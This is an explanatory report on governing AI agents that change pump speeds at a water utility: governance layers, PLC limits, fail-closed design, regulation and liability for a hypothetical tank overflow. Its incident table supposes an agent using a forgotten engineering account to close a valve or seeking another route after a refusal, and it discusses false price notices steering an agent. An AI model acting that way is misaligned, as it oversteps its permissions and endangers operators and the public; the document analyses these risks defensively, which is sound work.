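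A single governance layer is harder to justify for a utility that will only ever have one agent. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports that nearly 30% of organisations in a 2024 survey of the water sector spent at most a tenth of their cybersecurity budget on control systems. Large operators have more money but already run seven separate security tools on average, and 59% say the tools make operations more complicated, according to a Palo Alto Networks survey reported in Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). A governance layer would probably add to that number, since it replaces neither the firewall nor the intrusion detection.

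A small utility can manage with much less than Oswal and Cadeddu's design, which assumes that nobody can list an agent's actions in advance. They accept that checks inside the agent's own program are enough when the list of actions is short and fixed, no outside organisation is involved, and nobody else will need proof of what happened. The utility's agent meets only the first condition, because it relies on an outside price service and a regulator might want evidence after a burst main. But its actions fit on one page, so a relay server with a short list of numerical limits could handle most of the governance. Many small utilities, however, have no staff to spare to maintain that server.

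### One break-in instead of several

If a single governance layer held every credential, an attacker who took it over could command a pump, approve the command and write a false record of it. This worry is realistic, because the theft or misuse of credentials shared between IT and OT was one of the two most common types of incident in a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, 2026). CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with other US agencies, tells operators not to connect their IT and OT identity systems directly. A single layer that logs in to both could easily become that connection.

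Without the layer, though, the credentials would sit on the agent's own server, next to a model that reads text from outside the company. The better remedy is to split the layer in two. One part, on the business network, handles prices and tickets. The other runs on the relay server, has its own list of accounts, and accepts only a few kinds of request from the business side. An intruder in the business part could then request a pump speed but could not log in to SCADA.

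Limits in the PLC reduce the damage further, because they can prevent even an intruder who controls both parts from closing the pipeline valve at full flow. The intruder could still waste electricity or keep the tank lower than the fire service wants. In a company with hundreds of agents, these small losses could add up quickly.

The records also remain a weak point. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that someone with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only a person who held an earlier copy could prove the change.

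A layer can also fail without any attacker. During development, Oswal and Cadeddu's component for verifying records checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. It reported this status whenever there were no errors, and a disconnected component produces none. The utility could guard against this by sending a daily test command that the layer should refuse, such as one setting a speed of 9,000 revolutions per minute. The utility should address the command to a dummy controller in case the layer lets it through.

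### Commands that never reach the layer

A governance layer can't block commands that don't pass through it. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall, but does it know about the elevator?* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, the attackers who disrupted US water systems in 2026 connected directly to PLCs that were reachable from the internet. A governance layer for agents would not have stopped them. It also doesn't check changes an engineer makes by turning a dial on the pump's own panel.

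The same gap can hide AI systems that the operator owns. Another SANS survey in 2026 found that 26% of working AI deployments in OT could write data or commands to control systems, and respondents didn't know whether a further 26% could. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) explains that this is hard to establish because a typical deployment combines one company's AI platform, another's cloud and a third's control equipment, and nobody documents whether the combination can send commands.

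Oswal and Cadeddu treat finding unknown agents as a separate task, because the governance layer can't detect an agent that never contacts it. They suggest comparing the agents in a company's code with those running on its servers and with the credentials it has issued. A credential in use that matches no known program deserves urgent attention. They have written software that scans code for agents, but their running system doesn't use it yet.

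So the layer's log covers only part of what happened to the pump, and the utility has to close the other routes with firewalls and protect the equipment with limits in the PLC. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) similarly concludes that run-time checks usually can't make agents in general safe if their access is already too broad.

### Meaning lost in translation

To apply one policy everywhere, the layer has to describe actions in common terms, which can leave out what an operator knows. For example, "stop pump" is a safe command when the tank is nearly full but could be disastrous if the pump cools a bearing or feeds a fire main. CISA warns that standard IT security tools often can't work with industrial protocols, and that predicting how a command will affect the process takes a sophisticated understanding of the plant.

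Oswal and Cadeddu's governance layer lets each customer define its own actions instead of choosing from a fixed list. A water engineer could define "stop pump 2" and "stop fire pump" as different actions with different rules. The layer blocks any undefined action and records the attempt, so staff can decide whether to add a definition. It also keeps old versions of each definition, so an investigator can look up what "isolate pipeline" meant last March.

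However, definitions go out of date. If a technician replaces pump 2 with a larger model, a request for 1,300 revolutions per minute looks the same as before, but the new pump moves more water, so the tank fills faster than the layer calculates. Someone who understands both the equipment and the layer must update the layer whenever the equipment changes. That person may be hard to replace. In the SANS survey of industrial security, 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk.

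### A pump that must keep running

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that the layer should fail closed when it breaks down, because a layer that fails open protects the company only when nothing is wrong. They accept that an outage of the layer would then stop every agent behind it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* also makes refusal the default, but concedes that this could itself cause failures when time is short.

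The hilltop tank gives the water utility some slack. Suppose the utility also has a booster pump that supplies a high district with no tank in between. Demand is low at night, so the agent runs the pump at 900 revolutions per minute. At 05:00 the governance layer's server crashes. At 06:30 people start taking showers and the agent requests 1,200, but the request can't get through. The pump stays at 900 and the pressure falls. If a pipe loses pressure, dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks.

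The harm came from blocking a good command. It would be even worse if the agent's last command expired at 06:00 and the pump stopped altogether.

Failing open would not solve this safely, because anyone able to crash the layer could remove all its checks. Instead, the pump should be able to run without either the agent or the layer. The PLC measures the pressure in the district and adjusts the pump's speed to hold it at, say, 4 bar. The agent may request a slightly different pressure, within a range that engineers have set, and the PLC returns to 4 bar when permission for the change expires. If the layer crashes at 05:00, it can then fail closed while the PLC keeps the pressure safe, and the utility only uses a little more electricity.

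This arrangement also avoids a drawback that Oswal and Cadeddu accept in their design, where the layer has to be as reliable as the most critical thing it governs. With a local fallback, the critical function no longer depends on the layer. CISA gives similar advice for networks, telling operators to build autonomy into each zone so that the zone can keep working when outside connections fail.

During an outage, the layer can restrict actions according to their risk. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), high-risk actions stop when the checking component responds too slowly, while lower-risk ones may continue if the system logs them and alerts someone. Repeated failures switch the whole system to a reduced mode. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) describes one such mode, in which an agent that behaves abnormally may only read or search. The utility's agent could keep reading the historian and opening tickets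 while it waited for permission to change pump speeds again.

Operators also need a way to control the pump without the layer. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts that expire quickly and leave a detailed record. Such an account bypasses the layer by design, so the agent must not be able to get its password. A switch on the pump's panel is a better option than an emergency account.

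Local fallback also has limits. A fallback program that nobody has run for five years may contain settings for a pump that no longer exists. In a chemical plant where many units depend on each other, the only simple fallback may be an orderly shutdown, which is expensive and can be hazardous. The case for letting an agent change setpoints is much weaker in such a plant.

### Four alternatives

One alternative is a read-only agent, which receives a copy of the plant's data through a unidirectional gateway. CISA notes that OT networks already tend to push data out and limit what comes in, and official guidance on AI favours the same direction of flow. This arrangement is strong because it doesn't depend on software rules. A false notice about electricity prices could still mislead the model, but the model couldn't send any message to the plant's valves.

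*Agentic AI in the Physical World* (Atlan, 2026) recommends a looser version, in which the agent sends a proposal to a screen, an operator approves it, and a fixed, prewritten script sends the command. Atlan would first run the agent unseen for four to eight weeks and compare its proposals with what the best operators did. This trial is sensible, but agreement with operators is an imperfect test because an agent that found a better schedule would score lower. Approval also needs a path back into the plant, so this version gives up the physical guarantee. Operators can also approve bad advice, as the experiments on approval fatigue found.

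The water utility would lose little, because the agent could propose the night's schedule at 17:00 and an operator could type it into SCADA. The utility would mainly lose the agent's ability to respond at 02:00, when nobody is at the desk.

One alternative is to keep **separate controls in each domain**. The IT department governs the agent's email and tickets, the plant's engineers govern SCADA, and no component covers both. Each team works with systems it understands, and no single breach gives access to everything. This arrangement also suits how most companies work. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 74% of respondents had not integrated their IT and OT security operations. Of those, 44% blamed incompatible technology and 44% blamed the teams' differing priorities. A shared layer would need a level of cooperation that many companies haven't achieved on simpler projects.

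But this arrangement gives almost no protection against the false price notice, because each permission is correct on its own. Only a separate limit in the PLC would prevent the valve from closing. The agent's records would also stay split between several logs.

**Existing interlocks and safety systems.** The utility could let the agent send any command and rely on the equipment to reject dangerous ones. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI threats, recommends checking AI-generated setpoints against equipment limits, as control systems already do with operators' entries. He would also cap how fast values can change, flag unusual ones, and require a person to approve changes that affect safety.

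Unlike a central layer, these limits apply to every command, whether it comes from the agent, a tired operator or an intruder. At the utility, they would prevent both the pressure surge and the overflowing tank.

But interlocks wouldn't stop the agent from pumping through the most expensive hours or keeping the tank just above its minimum every evening. They also protect only against dangers that engineers thought of when building the plant. Safety equipment is a last defence, and engineers expect it to act rarely. If an agent pushed the tank to its float switch every week, one sticking switch would be enough to cause a flood.

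One alternative is for the utility to keep language models out of pump control altogether. The PLC's level program and a timer can already use the cheap night rate, and the predictive method that Ürkmez and colleagues tested on a model of Randers can do better, also without a language model. Engineers can test such programs in advance, and staff don't have to work out afterwards why a language model produced the value 1,300.

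In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company, warns that when AI enters the control loop, its supplier could fail overnight, and the added complexity makes the causes of accidents harder to find. He believes companies would adopt the same products less eagerly if they weren't called "AI". Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it benefits from these concerns, but both warnings are reasonable. Lee advises keeping the ability to operate without AI, not rejecting it.

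A ban on agents in control means losing their ability to use information in ordinary language, such as a notice about a festival. It also needs enforcement, and a utility can't be sure that it has no agent in control if it doesn't know whether its supplier's software can write to the plant's control system.

| Option at the water utility | What it prevents | What it still permits | What the utility gives up |
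|---|---|---|---|
| Governance layer with limits in the PLC | Closing the valve during a pumping task; pumping for too long | Poor choices within the limits; commands by other routes | Money and staff time; the agent's savings during an outage |
| Read-only agent | Any direct command from the agent | An operator following bad advice | Changes when nobody is on duty |
| Separate controls | Use of systems outside each account | A price notice leading to a valve command | One record and one place to withdraw access |
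| Interlocks alone | Pressure surges and overflow, whoever sends the command | Wasted electricity; a tank kept too low | Refusals based on the task, and the reasons behind each command |
| No agents in control | Agents' mistakes in pumping | Mistakes by people and ordinary software | Use of notices in ordinary language |

The utility can combine most of these. Limits in the PLC are worth having under every option, because people and intruders can send bad commands too. Once those limits are in place, the governance layer offers a narrower benefit than its proponents usually describe, which is to stop actions that are physically safe but wrong for the task and to keep a usable record.

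### Could people run the plant by hand?

If the agent and the layer both fail, the PLC can take over. If SCADA fails too, or the utility has to disconnect it during an attack, people may have to drive to the pumps and operate them by hand.

In its ninth annual survey of industrial security, the SANS Institute asked practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Christopher (2026) presented the survey in November in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) reports the answers of 696 practitioners.

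| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |

The 15% figure concerns the loss of central control, which is far more serious than the loss of an agent, so it doesn't mean that 85% of plants would stop if their AI failed. The 40% who did not know may include security staff who have never asked the operators. Even so, a company that has not rehearsed manual operation for two days shouldn't count on being able to do it.

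Security leaders were much more confident. All who answered expected the plant to keep running if the company's IT were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual control for a time. SANS cautions that this group was small. Leaders also said that only 58% of their practice exercises required plant managers and front-line staff to take part, though these are the people who would have to keep the plant running.

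Water utilities may be better prepared. In Parsons's survey, 61% had tested manual operation and confirmed that it worked, but the question didn't specify a minimum duration. An earlier SANS Institute survey, in 2023, found that 56% of industrial organisations had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual operation. The three surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether this ability is declining.

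Official guidance is to plan for longer than 48 hours. In May 2026 CISA advised operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for "weeks to months" of isolated operation, Cybersecurity Dive reports, and to practise switching to manual operation in case isolation fails. Running in isolation is easier than running manually, because a plant cut off from the internet can still use its own SCADA.

An agent could slowly make manual operation harder. If it schedules the pumps for three years, newer operators may never have scheduled them by hand, and the experienced ones may have retired. The utility could run one shift a month without the agent and practise full manual control once a year. SANS recommends annual tests that include the operators who would run the plant by hand. Among organisations that test every year and fully include industrial systems in their recovery plans, 46% expected to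 restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and well-run companies may be more likely to test.

### What the choice depends on

The most important consideration is how much the agent adds to what a simpler system can do. Suppose the utility moves 500 kilowatt-hours of pumping a night to a cheaper rate, saving 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would save $25 a night, or about $9,000 a year, but a timer could achieve most of that. If the agent improves on the timer by 10%, it adds about $900 a year, which would not cover the upkeep of even a modest governance layer. A read-only agent would suit this small utility better. A company with 200 such pumps would gain about $180,000 a year and might well decide differently.

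The utility also needs to know the worst the agent could do within the equipment's limits. If the PLC already prevents surges and overflow, the worst outcome may be a high electricity bill, and a simple layer is enough. If an old controller accepts any value, the utility should fix that before giving an agent write access, because nothing else would stop a harmful command that the layer let through by mistake.

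Staffing may decide whether an operator can use a single governance layer. Someone has to update the layer's rules when a pump changes, test the fallback program, and notice when a check has silently stopped working. John Strand, who owns a security company, complains in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that security recommendations often ignore how hard old systems are to isolate or replace. A utility whose only control engineer already looks after such equipment would have to maintain the governance layer as well to supervise its first agent.

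## What do current rules require, and who answers for the agent's actions?

Very little binding law mentions AI agents that control physical equipment, but a utility that lets an agent change pump speeds must still follow older rules on safety, cybersecurity and negligence, which apply whatever software it runs. Technical standards become binding when a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. Most government documents about AI in industrial plants are advisory, but a court might use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

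### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets heavy duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Manufacturing isn't on that list, though AI with a safety function in a machine may be high-risk under the Act's separate rules for products.

It is unclear whether the water utility's agent is a safety component. The Act's definition covers components that perform a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property. The agent only saves electricity, so it has no safety function, but its failure might flood a street. The Act's introductory text supports a narrower reading, in which a safety component directly protects people or infrastructure. It gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. If limits in the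 PLC prevent surges and overflow whatever the agent does, it is also harder to argue that the agent's failure endangers anyone.

A governance layer made only of fixed, human-written rules would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes such software. A layer that uses a language model to judge dangerous commands could itself be a high-risk safety component.

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer, here the utility, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents. A utility that itself connects a general-purpose model to SCADA may also become the provider if the resulting system is high-risk.

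The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the supporting standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Operators should check the consolidated text of the Act before relying on the later dates.

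### Cybersecurity law in Europe and North America

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large companies in energy, water and parts of manufacturing. Each country applies it through its own law, so details vary. Companies must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. Their boards must approve the measures and can be liable if the company breaks the rules.

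NIS2 has no special rules for AI agents. But its definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, so an agent's mistake that interrupts the water supply may count as one. After a significant incident, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A utility that needs a week to match its SCADA events with the agent's trace would struggle to explain the incident in its 72-hour notification.

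In North America, the strictest rules apply to the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which are mandatory for the bulk power system in the United States and much of Canada. They focus on equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A computer that lets an agent send setpoints to a large generator could well meet that test, while one that only analyses exported data probably would not.

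These standards are written for human users. Anyone with electronic access to the more important systems needs training and a background check, and an agent can have neither. A power company would presumably apply both requirements to the staff who control the agent, but the standards don't specify how to treat the agent itself. Companies must also authorise changes to the software on important systems. It is unclear how this applies to a model in a supplier's cloud, which the supplier can update without installing anything at the plant.

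A US water utility has far fewer federal duties. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. It sets no technical security standard comparable to NERC's.

### Why language models fit safety certification poorly

Engineers certify protective equipment under functional safety standards, mainly IEC 61508 and, for process plants, IEC 61511. They first identify each hazard and decide how much a protective function must reduce the risk. They then write exact requirements, design the function, test it against those requirements and have independent assessors examine the result. They must also analyze the effects of any later change.

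Each safety function has a safety integrity level, which limits how often it may fail when the process needs it. For functions that are rarely needed, the average failure rate can be at most one in 10 at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4.

Testing alone cannot easily show that a language model meets these limits. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure. This chance falls below 5% only at about 300 tests, so a company would need roughly 300 tests without a failure to support a claim of level 2, and 3,000 for level 3. The tests would also have to resemble real emergencies, and a new version of the model would need its own. The automatic check in Anthropic's experiment missed about one dangerous command in nine, which is too many even for level 1.

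Besides the numbers, assessors expect engineers to trace every requirement to a part of the design and to a test. An engineer can point to the line in a PLC program that stops the pump at 4.5 metres, but can't identify a part of a language model that does this. The model may also produce different answers to the same prompt. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in software at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

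From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components in machines whenever the components' behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is debatable whether this covers a language model that stays fixed after training.

Keeping the agent out of the safety system avoids most of these problems, but the failure limits apply only if the process needs the protection no more than once a year. If the agent's pumping made the float switch act more often, engineers would have to reassess the switch, even though the agent has no connection to it.

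### Two sets of advice from governments

In December 2025 agencies from seven countries published the joint guidance on AI in OT led by CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre. They are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT because they can produce plausible but false information. They also advise operators to:

- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop
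- push data out of the plant, or pass it through a broker, so that the AI has no permanent connection into OT
- log the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines
- set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control

The agencies want operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job.

In their advice on data flow, the agencies explain how readings should leave the plant but give much less detail on how an approved setpoint should get back in, which is a practical gap for an agent that changes equipment. They mainly recommend sending new connections through the plant's existing buffer network or a jump host, a hardened computer that remote users must pass through.

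In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries published guidance specifically on AI agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to verify identity and permission for each request at a central policy decision point. A person should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies wrote this guidance for IT environments and refer readers who run OT to the December principles.

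The two documents are mostly compatible, but they differ on whether the utility should use its agent. Changing the speed of a pump that supplies a town is hard to call low-risk, so a strict reading of the May guidance would rule it out. The December principles leave room for active control with a person involved. If the PLC already prevents physical damage, the utility could reasonably argue that the remaining risk is low enough to satisfy both documents.

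The two documents also recommend different responses to trouble, and a plant needs both. The May guidance favours agents that stop and ask a person when uncertain, while the December principles favour returning to conventional automation.

Even together, they fall short of a complete governance layer.

| Function of the layer | December 2025 principles | May 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | Distinct identity in logs | Cryptographic identity for each agent |
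| Decide on each action | Not covered | Central decision point |
| Check the plant's state | Safe bounds for detecting problems | Not covered |
| Involve a person | For critical operations | For high-impact actions |
| Keep a record | Inputs, outputs and times | Detailed logs that the agent can't alter |

The main omission is a check of each command against current plant conditions. The December principles recommend safe operating bounds, but mainly to detect drift and faults. The utility could follow both documents without setting up a check that blocks a 60-minute pump command but allows a 15-minute one.

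### Zero trust and change control

A central decision point could also conflict with the April 2026 zero trust guidance for OT, in which CISA and other US agencies warn against direct links between IT and OT identity systems. Splitting the layer between the business network and the relay server would satisfy both sets of advice.

In their zero trust guidance, CISA and its partners also recommend a formal process for changes. Reviewers examine a proposed change for technical soundness, safety, and effects on operations and maintenance. Managers then authorise it, and staff back up the whole system before and after the change. The process covers security policies as well as equipment, so a new limit in the governance layer would need a review. Reviewing every pump speed change this way would be unworkable. The utility could instead review the permitted range and the agent's configuration, including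 each new model version, and treat speeds within the range as normal operation.

The US military has more detailed requirements for its own equipment. MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* describes 105 activities and outcomes that the Pentagon set out in November 2025, 84 of them as a minimum target. The National Security Agency (NSA) followed in October 2026 with a document mainly for defence and national security systems. The NSA's announcement gave no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the NSA sees AI in OT as a source of new risks. However, a civilian water utility can treat the document as advice.

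### NIST's unfinished profile

The planned guidance closest to the utility's problem is from NIST. Its April 2026 concept note lists IT, OT and ICS together as places where infrastructure operators will use AI. NIST intends to write a profile, a guide that applies its voluntary AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The note's examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, within tested limits, and optimisation systems that alert supervisors when conditions worsen. NIST wants the profile to address old equipment, predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation. It has asked for input on governance problems specific to OT and ICS, and on existing policies that need reinterpreting for AI.

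No draft seems to have appeared. NIST's project page offers a mailing list and a planned discussion channel, and there seems to be no public record of what commenters have said about agents. NIST released a preliminary draft of its separate Cyber AI Profile in December 2025, but Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes it as a general cybersecurity guide for organisations that use AI.

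A May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants gives some idea of what people want from guidance on agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants pointed out that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach many services. Responders may have to withdraw the agent's credentials and permissions instead. At the water utility, that would mean blocking the agent at the relay server as well as shutting down its own server.

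MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its incident guidance and may add a section on malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks.

### What counts as an AI control incident

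US agencies now often write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", because President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026. The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies don't have to revise older documents (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). Outside government, it usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so operators looking for official advice may need to search for both terms. For example, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists "super intelligence" beside operational technology among the risks for companies to manage.

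On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI. ExecutiveGov lists their five stages as preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit, for limiting the task or ensuring human oversight. The National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system. The agencies' examples include manipulating physical actuators in unauthorised ways, so an agent that moved a valve without permission could qualify. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

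"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The definition therefore excludes actions that result from prompt injection. Applied to the water utility, it gives these results:

| Event | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a forgotten engineering account and uses it to close the valve | Yes |
| After a refusal, the agent looks for another route to the valve, but a firewall blocks it | Probably a near-miss |
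| An intruder's false price notice leads the agent to close the valve | No, but it is a cybersecurity incident |
| The agent chooses a wasteful pump speed within its limits | No, because it compromises no control |
| The agent follows a technician's unauthorised request in a ticket | Unclear, because the technician is neither an attacker nor someone entitled to give the order |

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to the exclusion of prompt injection. The article also criticises the monitoring list for leaving out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but both points matter to a plant. The utility should use one process for reporting and investigating valve movements, because staff may not know for days whether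 an attacker was involved.

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as particularly concerned about unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, and some would suit a utility. For example, before restarting an agent, staff should confirm that its monitors, logs and shutdown mechanism work, and replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. They should also preserve refused requests, which may show what the agent was trying to do.

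The agencies recommend shutting down affected agents automatically and pausing similar ones. This practice needs adapting for a plant, where it is safe only if the PLC can take over every pump those agents were managing.

### Who answers for one wrong setpoint

Suppose the utility replaces pump 2 with a larger one. At 1,300 revolutions per minute, the new pump delivers 120 litres per second instead of 92. The integrator (the company that connected the agent to SCADA) had set up the governance layer's tank calculation for the old pump, and nobody updates it.

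One evening the price service wrongly lists an expensive hour as cheap. The tank is at 4.0 metres, and the agent asks to run the pump at 1,300 revolutions per minute for 25 minutes. The layer predicts a level of 4.5 metres and approves the command. But the new pump delivers 432 cubic metres an hour while the town uses 91, so the tank gains 341 an hour and reaches its 4.6-metre overflow after about 21 minutes. The float switch, which nobody has tested for three years, sticks, and this PLC has no high-level cut-off, so water floods a neighbour's basement.

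The agent has no legal personality, so any liability falls on people and companies.

| Party | What it should have done | Main source of the duty | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the utility) | Reviewed the limits after changing the pump; tested the float switch | Water and safety law; negligence | How far it may rely on the layer's approval |
| Integrator | Explained which settings depend on the pump | Contract; possibly the AI Act | Who is the provider when several companies assemble an agent |
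| Equipment supplier | Supplied correct pump data and a controller that works as documented | Contract; product law | Whether a controller that accepts any valid command is defective |
| Model provider | Documented the model and disclosed known problems | Contract; the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Whether a plausible but wrong output makes a model defective |
| Data service | Supplied correct prices | Contract, often with a disclaimer | Whether it should have foreseen physical damage |

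The utility would probably have to answer first, since it runs the tank and neglected the switch. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise say, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." The utility might then try to recover money from the integrator, and the outcome would depend on what their contract said about replacing equipment. The model provider's position looks much stronger because the agent made a sensible request given the information it had. The minimal action record would help show this if it included the pump flow used in the tank calculation.

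The pump ran at that hour because the price was wrong, but a correct price on another night would have led to the same overflow. A court might still consider the price service partly responsible. The service would be more likely to avoid liability if the contract described its prices as information for planning and nobody had told it that an agent would act on them automatically.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make some of these claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product and lets an injured person claim for a defect without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so an agent the utility bought earlier would stay under the old rules. The directive could help the neighbour whose basement flooded, but not the utility, because it compensates individuals and excludes property used only for business.

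The directive can also cover a digital service that a product needs to function, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. A price feed that the integrator built into the agent might qualify, but one that the utility chose and connected itself probably would not. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national negligence law still governs many other claims.

In the United States, liability depends largely on state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product, so voluntary guidance could matter in a dispute. Lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect the October practices to become a benchmark for reasonable design and deployment. A utility that ignored them would then have to explain why. The lawyers also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

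Certification would settle only part of the dispute. The International Society of Automation's *ISASecure to Develop Certification Scheme for Commercial Components Procured by US Government* (2026) announces a scheme for controllers in US national security systems, based on the same standards series that covers zones and conduits. A certificate would be evidence that the supplier built a secure controller, but not that the integrator entered the right pump flow.

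Contracts can settle more of these questions in advance. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre advise operators to require suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products and to report signs that the AI may give improper advice. Operators should also keep the ability to switch those features off. Participants in NIST's workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident notification. For this flood, the most useful term would have named who must update the tank calculation whenever the utility replaces a pump.
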